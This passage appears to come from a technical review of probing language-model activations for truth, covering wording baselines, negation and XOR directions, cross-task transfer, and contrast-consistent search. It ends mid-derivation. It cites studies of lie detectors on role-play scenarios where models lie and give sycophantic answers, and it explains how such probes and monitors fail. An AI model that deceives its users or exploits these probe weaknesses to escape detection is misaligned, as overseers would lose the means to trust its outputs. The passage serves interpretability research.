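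Garg expresses such results as a share of *headroom*, the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. Here the baseline is 0.49, the best possible score is 1, and the probe scores 0.97, so it recovers (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom.

The baseline classifier scored 0.00 on smaller_than, so it got every statement wrong. It had learned which words make "larger than" statements true, and the same words make "smaller than" statements false. A probe for truth should score near 1 on both datasets, and a probe that had learned nothing relevant would score near 0.5. The 13B probe scored 0.07, so it must have learned something other than truth that goes with true statements in one dataset and false statements in the other, such as whether the first number is bigger. It may have picked this up from the words or from the model's own comparison of the numbers. The 70B probe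 scored 0.55 and seems to have learned some mixture of truth and a feature like this, with neither dominating.

For the cities, the baseline scored 0.35 because the negated statements repeat the same pairs of city and country with "not" inserted, which flips the label. A classifier that memorizes the original pairs therefore gets the negated ones wrong. The linear version of the baseline, which memorized less, scored 0.47. The 70B probe's 0.37 is close to the baseline's 0.35 but may have a different cause.

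In the first two rows, the training data combined statements with opposite wording cues. Words that go with true statements in larger_than go with false ones in smaller_than, so across the two datasets the cue is almost uncorrelated with the label, and the mean difference should contain almost none of the cue.

### Guessing a user's age from a conversation

Garg applied the same baseline to a single dataset used to train probes for both reading and steering. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Their *reading* probes take activations after the model is prompted with a question about the user. Their *control* probes, which they used for steering, take activations at the end of the user's message.

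| Attribute | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores slightly below the baseline. The share of headroom is useless here because the baseline is so close to the maximum score that a difference of one or two points changes the share drastically.

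GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, rather than real people, played the users in these conversations, and they wrote each user's assigned attribute into the messages. The baseline was equally accurate when given only the user's messages, at 0.91 to 0.98. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Part of the cue is therefore how GPT-3.5 portrays such people, which may bear little resemblance to how they actually write.

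As Garg notes, the result doesn't rule out that the model forms a picture of its user. A good reader would also infer someone's age from what they write. But an accuracy of 0.96 doesn't show whether a direction represents the user's age or the vocabulary that GPT-3.5 gives to older characters. The same is true of a steering vector made from the same conversations.

### What a high or low baseline can establish

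High baseline accuracy shows that the texts contain a cue to the label, but it doesn't show that a probe uses that cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the baseline is a different model. The language model may also barely represent the cue at the layer and token where the probe takes its activations.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed that a dataset can contain cues to the label without a model relying on them. They took examples from SNLI and a related dataset that a classifier could solve from one sentence, and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding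 her ox in a desert" true.

A model trained on the flawed data gave the new correct label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the eighth. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right on 16% of the SNLI examples and 24.3% of the others. So a model can learn the intended task even from data that allows a shortcut.

That finding is less reassuring for probes than it may seem, because Srikanth and Rudinger trained an entire network, which could learn to combine the two sentences. A linear probe can only weight what is already in the activations, and the mean difference is almost certain to include any available cue from the wording.

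A natural response is to count only how far a probe scores above the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts this rule and describes it as the control that probing studies most often omit. For example, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies detected flattering responses from Gemma, a Google model, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets. The activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. A high baseline doesn't undermine a probe that clearly exceeds it, however. Garg found that the spelling of place names explains 61% of the variation in their coordinates worldwide, while published probes on Llama-2 explain 88% to 91%.

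But a probe can beat the baseline and still depend on the cue. In the two-number model with ρ = 0.5, a classifier that sees only the cue is right 75% of the time. The discriminant is right 87% of the time, but partly because it uses the cue.

Texts with misleading wording reveal whether a probe depends on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. The probes got 79% right and the two stronger text baselines got about 62%, so the probes rely on more than the wording patterns the baselines learned.

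A low baseline score rules out only the cues that the baseline can learn. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.591 on SNLI, but Feng and colleagues' classifier gets 70.1% of the three-way labels right from the hypotheses alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had failed before. They also built a version of the dataset with code words hidden in both sentences, which reveal the label only in combination. A classifier can label this version perfectly if it sees both sentences, but can do no better than chance if it sees only one.

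The amount of training data also affects how well a wording-only baseline scores. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-frequency baseline for toxic language scored 0.836 with 500 labelled texts and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe needs fewer examples to find some cues because the language model has already learned that words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are related, while an n-gram classifier has to learn each word separately.

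A wording-only baseline can't detect some cues, however much data it gets. It scores 0.46 on the city statements, but this doesn't rule out a cue that a probe could use, because Marks and Tegmark found that the true statements also tend to be more probable as text. An n-gram classifier trained on a few hundred sentences can't detect that "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is more probable than a false version of the sentence, but the language model whose activations the probe uses can.

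## Why do truth directions fail on negated statements and new tasks?

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but changes little of its wording. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but it still pairs Paris with France, so a probe that responds to familiar pairings would score it as true. The earliest truth probes were trained on very few negated statements, and when researchers tested such probes on negations, most did worse than guessing.

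### Probes trained on affirmative statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in sentences from tables and made the false versions by substituting a value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

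With activations from the best layer of Meta's OPT-6.7b, the probe averaged 71% accuracy, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. The same kind of classifier averaged only 54% with sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. So OPT's activations contained something that tracked truth on new topics, which BERT's embeddings mostly lacked.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on three late layers of the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. They added a seventh dataset, on capitals, and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. Then they negated some of the statements about facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

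| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | other topics, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | other topics, affirmative | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | all topics, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | other topics, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | other topics, affirmative | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
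| Negated companies | all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

If a probe ignored "not", it would get a negated fact wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy on negated facts at layer 52 would be about 19%. The actual accuracy was 37.3%, roughly midway between 19% and chance, so the probe seems to have learned a mixture of familiarity and truth, with more weight on familiarity.

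Levinstein and Herrmann considered the results with wider training especially damaging, because those probes had trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on negations from another topic. But training on the affirmative versions may have made the test harder. A flexible probe can memorize that a sentence about the earth orbiting the sun is true, and then give the wrong answer when "not" is added.

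They also gave a reason to expect probes to fail on more than negation. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and across such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify, being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. One of Azaria and Mitchell's statements lists five human senses, which most people accept but which isn't unambiguously true. If that statement is labeled "true", a probe for common belief fits the label better than a probe for truth. Disputed claims, where truth and common belief might differ, are harder to add to a dataset than negations because researchers must first settle who is right.

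### Text that is probable but not true

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets partly in response to these failures. They kept the statements simple so that a failure is unlikely to result from the model not knowing the facts. Among the negated statements, the false ones also tend to be more probable as text than the true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For the Spanish translation statements, it is 0.95 and −0.89 for their negations.

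Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset called "likely" to find out how a probe for probability alone would behave. It contains 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings classified the Spanish translations accurately, as expected from the correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. By contrast, the probes trained on cities and negated cities labelled nearly all the negated Spanish translations correctly in the two larger models, which probability can't explain.

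Steering separated truth from probability less clearly. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference from the "likely" data scored 0.70 at making the model label false Spanish translations TRUE, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference from the cities data. In the 70B model, it scored 0.68, against 0.58 for the cities data. It scored lower at making the models label true translations FALSE, with 0.54 in the 13B model and 0.27 in the 70B model. A vector made from text with no truth value could therefore push the model towards TRUE about as hard as a truth vector. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish translations. Steering on the negated translations would have been a better test.

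### Why statements and their opposites help

Marks and Tegmark explain the negation failure by distinguishing features that correlate with truth in two datasets from features that correlate with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. Their example of the second kind is close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Statements that pair a city with a closely associated country are true when affirmative and false when negated.

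In the two-number model, the first number represents truth and the second represents association. In affirmative statements, association always matches the truth label, and the mean difference between true and false ones is (2, 6). A probe using this direction therefore classifies a true negated statement at (1, −3), such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", as false.

For negated statements alone, the mean difference is (2, −6). With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the two mean differences average to (2, 0), and the association disappears. Adding negations also helps a trained probe, because they include the exceptions that the affirmative dataset lacked.

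Adding negated statements about cities improved transfer, but mostly to other statements containing "not", so the probe may have learned only to handle that word. Number comparisons support the explanation more strongly. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements, accuracy rose on datasets that resemble neither.

The effect on steering was mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated city statements raised the mean difference's score for turning false into true from 0.77 to 0.85, and for the reverse from 0.90 to 0.97. Adding "smaller than" statements lowered these scores from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53, even though the resulting probes classified the Spanish statements more accurately. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in that model, so most of the mean difference cancels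 when they are combined, which may be why the scores fell. In the 70B model, where both separate along a common direction, the added statements hardly changed the scores.

Training on statements and their opposites removes only features whose relation to truth reverses between the two. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" are both true, but they are also both commonly believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish truth from those properties.

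### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this explanation into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors t_G and t_P minimize the squared error. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

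The formula gives a mean difference of 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The earlier arithmetic is the case where t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences with Japan. So on these data, t_P tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of negation. Marks and Tegmark's close association would produce the same pattern.

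Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using six topics and leaving one out each time for testing. On the unseen topic, t_G had an AUROC near 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P's was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. After they averaged out the variation unrelated to truth, two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variation and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. They found no important third component when they added German translations and sentences with "and" or "or". They found a similar pattern in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

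Some truth-related information lay outside the two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, and they recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic so that these features cancel out. When they added "and" sentences to the training data, the new probe transferred to "and" and "or" sentences about other topics, which suggests some further shared structure. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

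Their classifier uses the score along t_G and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, so the cut-off can differ between the two kinds of statement. On unseen topics it reached 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for the mean difference. They also tried it on role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. One of the researchers judged 49 of the model's replies to be clear lies and 55 to be clearly truthful. On these replies, their classifier reached 93.8%, the mean difference 90.5% and logistic regression 79%.

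The gap between the first two classifiers is about three replies. A small gap is expected because all the classifiers were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. With that balance, the mean difference in the formula equals 2t_G, apart from differences between topics, so the choice of data had already largely isolated t_G.

### A cue that never varies can still reverse a probe

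A cue that simply adds to the activation and is the same in every training text drops out of the mean difference. Negation doesn't behave this way. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can reverse when "not" appears, even though the absence of "not" was constant in the training data and correlated with nothing.

These failures occur because the model represents a combination of negation and truth. The *exclusive-or* (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is yes when exactly one of them is yes. If yes is +1 and no is −1, the XOR is the product of the two features with its sign reversed. The τ·p in Bürger and colleagues' formula is such a product, so t_P is an XOR direction.

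*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), a post on an online forum for AI researchers, examines a much broader claim by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah suggested that if a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when the model has no obvious use for it. For example, a model that linearly represents "this statement is true" and "this text mentions a river" would also linearly represent the XOR of the two. The post's author found the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but concluded that Shah was right.

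The claim is surprising because a linear probe can't read the XOR of two features from those features alone. It can read "both" or "at least one" by adding the two features and changing the threshold, but no weighted sum of them separates the cases where they match from the cases where they differ. For a linear probe to read the XOR, the model needs to compute it and store it along another direction.

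The danger to probes follows in a few lines. Write the activation as

h = a·v_a + b·v_b + a·b·v_x + noise

where a is truth, b is some other feature, and the three vectors are perpendicular. Suppose that b = +1 in every training text. Then a·b equals a, and the difference between true and false texts is 2(v_a + v_x). Use this as a probe on texts where b = −1, where the difference between true and false texts is 2(v_a − v_x). The average gap between their scores is

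4(‖v_a‖² − ‖v_x‖²)

If v_x is half as long as v_a, the gap is 60% of what it was in training, and the probe still works. If they are equally long, the gap is zero. If v_x is longer, the probe ranks true texts below false ones. Training a wording-only baseline on the same texts would not reveal this problem, because b never varies in them.

The number of possible XORs limits how far the claim can extend. A model with N features has about 2^N possible XORs of two or more features, which is more than a trillion for 40 features, while an activation has only several thousand dimensions. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* considers the reply that these XORs may not use up the model's capacity, because they might be accidental by-products of some other useful computation.

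How much this matters depends on the length of v_x. Truth probes often transfer to new topics, where many features take values they never took in training. This would be hard to explain if XOR directions were usually as strong as the features they combine. Negation is the clearest known case in which the XOR direction outweighs the truth direction. Unlike an XOR with rivers, an XOR with negation has an obvious use. To evaluate "Paris is not in France", a model can first look up whether Paris is in France and then reverse the answer.

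### Negation at different depths

If models work this way, the flipping direction should dominate in early layers and truth in later ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate linear probe on affirmative city statements at each of the model's 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probes from the middle layers ranked negated statements correctly.

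At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the flipping direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

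They also suggest that early probes mainly capture surface features such as the presence of a negation. This explanation is incomplete because every statement in the negated dataset contains "not", so a probe that detected only negation would score at chance (an AUROC of 0.5). A probe that gets nearly every pair backwards must pick up which cities belong to which countries. The early layers seem to contain the looked-up fact before the model has applied "not" to it.

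Probing a later layer doesn't fully solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes used the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b and still failed. In Marks and Tegmark's largest model, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities did worse than chance on negated ones. Those were older models, and Levinstein and Herrmann used nonlinear probes and messier statements, so the studies differ in several ways. Varying negation in the training data is still safer than relying on the choice of layer.

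### Do different tasks have different truth directions?

Results conflict on whether truth directions transfer to new tasks, which may change far more than the one word that negation changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The labels were another language model's judgments of whether the probed model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between other sets.

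The probes' directions also differed between tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine between the two probes was below 0.5, though the probes for two of the general-knowledge sets had a cosine above 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few of the activation's 3,584 numbers, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. Probes trained on six tasks also did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

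Calling the probe directions "orthogonal" overstates how different they are. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.3 or 0.4 would be a considerable overlap. Two probes with a low cosine can also still agree, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the probes can differ greatly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

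*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. This measure predicted how well one probe would do on another's data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), whereas the ordinary cosine did so only moderately (R² = 0.56). The result is less remarkable than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test texts. If one probe is nearly perfect on those texts, a probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. The measure still shows that probes with a low ordinary cosine may give similar scores on real data.

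Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but they failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic answers, in which the model had first answered a science or mathematics question and then switched to the answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone.

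Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work in a single domain. To find the most general directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. To find the most specific directions, they removed those shared by all or several domains, then trained probes on single domains. These probes did well in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

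### What a joint probe proves

A single direction can classify every training domain without corresponding to a single kind of truth. Suppose that several tasks have mutually perpendicular truth directions, each three times as long as the standard deviation of the noise. A probe for one task would be right 99.9% of the time. A probe that used the sum of two tasks' directions would be right 98% of the time on each, and one that used the sum of seven would be right 87% of the time on each. On an eighth task, whose direction is perpendicular to the other seven, that last probe would be right 50% of the time.

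Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven tasks at once performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues mention that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. Testing the directions on a domain left out of training can settle whether they are, since a combination could also perform well on every training domain.

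The evidence is divided on whether probes transfer to a task left out of training. Azizian and colleagues saw clear losses on the omitted task. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. Azizian and colleagues' six training tasks may have been too few to cancel the features specific to each.

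The most persuasive single result for a general direction comes from a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52. At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 across three datasets of statements about cities, negated statements about cities, and pairs of city statements joined by "and". Shared wording can't explain this result, because the equations and the city statements have almost none in common. Text probability can't explain it either, because true statements tend to be less probable in the negated dataset, where the probe's AUROC must have been at least 0.88 to give that average.

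Even this direction changes with context. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes for the simple factual statements became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question, although different wordings of the question gave similar probes. The question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on equations with two operations had transferred weakly to the factual statements, but their average AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt included a question. According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. That might be correct if the premise is relevant to the statement, but it means that the probe doesn't measure a fixed set of beliefs in the model. Instructions and assumed personas cause further shifts, and von Klinski and colleagues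 found that many lie detectors strongly track compliance with instructions.

### A cue, several kinds of truth, or missing knowledge

A probe may fail to transfer because it learned a spurious cue, because the model represents truth differently in the new domain, or because the model doesn't have the answer. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can determine which one applies to some of the failures.

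If a probe relies on a spurious cue, it should score below chance on texts where the cue predicts the wrong label, and adding such texts to the training data should help. The results for negation and for "larger than" and "smaller than" fit both predictions. The other two explanations, missing knowledge and an unrelated truth direction, do not readily account for an AUROC near 0, since either should leave a probe near 0.5.

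If the model lacks the answer, a probe should fail even when researchers train it on the new task. Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on their hardest equations, which had three operations, with a question in the prompt. Its AUROC was only 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But they didn't check whether the model could solve the equations, and the answer might have been present in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't detect.

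Probes sometimes fail on hard tasks even when the model has the relevant knowledge. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that count how many cities in a list belong to a country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore had usable information that the first probe missed, unless the second relied on a cue specific to its dataset. The model can check both cities in a list of two without counting, so the two probes may have read the results of different computations.

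Azizian and colleagues' results are the hardest to interpret because their labels mix truth with what the model knows. A model that gives a wrong answer often doesn't know the right one. Their probes may detect uncertainty, and uncertainty about a biology question could easily look different from an error in a long calculation. Low transfer between those tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has a common representation of truth for statements it can evaluate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more than two classes, so that not every statement has to be classed as true or false.

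Sycophantic answers are the best evidence for a separate kind of truth. A probe trained on them works, so the models contain the information, but assistant training seems to have changed how they represent it. In the 70B and 8B Llama base models, which have not had this training, probes for the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the assistant versions, it was 0.62 and 0.59. However, a model may switch to an expert's answer because it was unsure of its own. In that case, the label "lie" is wrong, and the probe may be detecting doubt or deference.

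Steering gives some further support for domain-specific directions. Ying and colleagues steered an 8B Llama model with each direction and measured the change in the log probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are tiny, about 5% and 7% in the ratio of the two probabilities. The test also used only factual questions, which favours directions derived from factual data.

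A direction that works in only one domain could reflect a cue that occurs in only one dataset. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the statements for four of their five kinds of truth, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. The direction specific to logic might reflect how Gemini phrases a false inference. Testing it on logical statements from another source would show whether it works across the domain or only on this dataset.

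## What did unsupervised methods find instead of knowledge?

Probes trained on labelled data pick up cues that track the labels, but training without labels doesn't reliably keep irrelevant cues out. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), the best-known unsupervised method, relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. In experiments, CCS and similar methods often picked out some other prominent difference between the texts, such as the presence of a random word unrelated to the right answer.

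### Why do without labels?

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because they expected human labels to become less useful as models improve. A model that imitates people repeats their misconceptions, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. A probe trained on human labels may learn common belief instead of truth, which would make it useless on questions where the model's activations encode a more accurate answer. Burns and colleagues therefore wanted to find the answers in the activations without giving the probe any labels.

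### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

1. Collect yes/no questions and write out each one with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For movie reviews, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word "Yes" or "No" itself.
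4. Give a linear probe random starting weights θ and a constant b. For each text, compute p = σ(θ·x + b), where x is the normalized activation and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust θ and b to make the *loss*, a measure of how badly the probe meets the requirements below, as small as possible on average.
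6. For a new question, average p_yes and 1 − p_no, which should both be the probability that the answer is yes. Sort the questions by whether this average is above or below 0.5.

For one question, the loss is

(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the loss also includes a confidence term, on the right, which is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. If p_yes is 0.9 and p_no is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

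The CCS loss doesn't determine which group of questions has the answer "yes", because a probe that gets everything backwards is just as consistent as one that gets everything right. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the labels. They also described a way to choose between the two without labels, using sentences joined by "and". Joining a true statement to a false one makes a false sentence, so those sentences should fall on the "false" side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

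### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that the two possible answers were equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' adjusted answers.

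CCS is meant to work even when a model's output is wrong, so its performance in that case matters more than a gain of four points. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping that the models would continue the pattern, but most did not. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, did fall, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour, so the cause may have been that the extra text was unfamiliar. CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer.

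CCS probes often worked on tasks other than the one they had trained on, which suggests they hadn't learned a separate shortcut for each dataset. But the consistency rule may contribute little to their success. Classifying by the first principal component of the differences between normalized activations, which doesn't use the rule, averaged 70.1% accuracy, and Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

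### Any property of the questions can achieve a perfect loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for those that don't. The property could be anything, such as having more than ten words. Now imagine a probe that outputs

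p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h

The two outputs always sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h, so it answers "yes" to exactly the questions with more than ten words.

Truth is the special case in which h is 1 whenever the right answer is yes. The loss is no lower in this case than in the others.

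Real probes rarely reach a loss of zero, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem about imperfect ones. Take any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups. There is always another probe that has the same loss as the original and sorts the questions in the new way. To construct it, keep the original outputs wherever the two sortings agree, and replace p_yes and p_no by 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no wherever they disagree. The replacement reverses the prediction for a question but leaves the consistency term unchanged, because

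(1 − p_yes) + (1 − p_no) − 1 = −(p_yes + p_no − 1)

and squaring removes the minus sign. The confidence term needs a small correction first. In its original form, it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues used the square of the smallest of p_yes, p_no, 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no, which stays the same when the outputs flip.

The theorems don't prove that training will find any of these probes, or that a linear probe can produce the required outputs. On the training questions, the restriction to linear probes may exclude very little, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any sorting of the texts when there are fewer texts than dimensions in an activation. On new questions, it can succeed only by using something the model represents. So the theorems refute the logical argument that a low loss indicates knowledge, but they don't establish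 which feature CCS finds in practice. In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues call this an empirical question about which solutions training tends to favour.

### "Banana", "Shed" and a word that should have cancelled

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two versions of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, one with extra training on instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had done ten runs and kept the one with the lowest loss.

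In one experiment, a random half of the prompts about IMDb movie reviews ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Both texts in a pair got the same word, which had nothing to do with the review. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to about 50% accuracy at classifying the reviews. Principal component analysis and k-means, a method that sorts points into clusters, instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its starting weights, and a substantial number of its probes separated the two words perfectly.

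The effect was less uniform across other datasets and models. On BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages, Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, principal components and k-means still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the words. The instruction-trained T5 was more resistant, although some of its CCS probes also learned the words.

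These results are puzzling at first. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other should cancel anything they share, and both texts end in the same word. In the discussion under the forum post, the answer turned out to be the exclusive-or from the previous section. Let e be +1 if the label in the text is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let r be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The text is true when e and r match, so truth is the product e·r. Suppose that the model also represents the product of label and random word:

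activation = e·v_e + w·v_w + e·r·v_t + e·w·v_x + everything else the pair shares

Here v_t is the truth direction, and v_x is the direction for the combination of label and random word. Normalization removes v_e. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one removes v_w and everything else the pair shares. What remains is

difference = 2r·v_t + 2w·v_x

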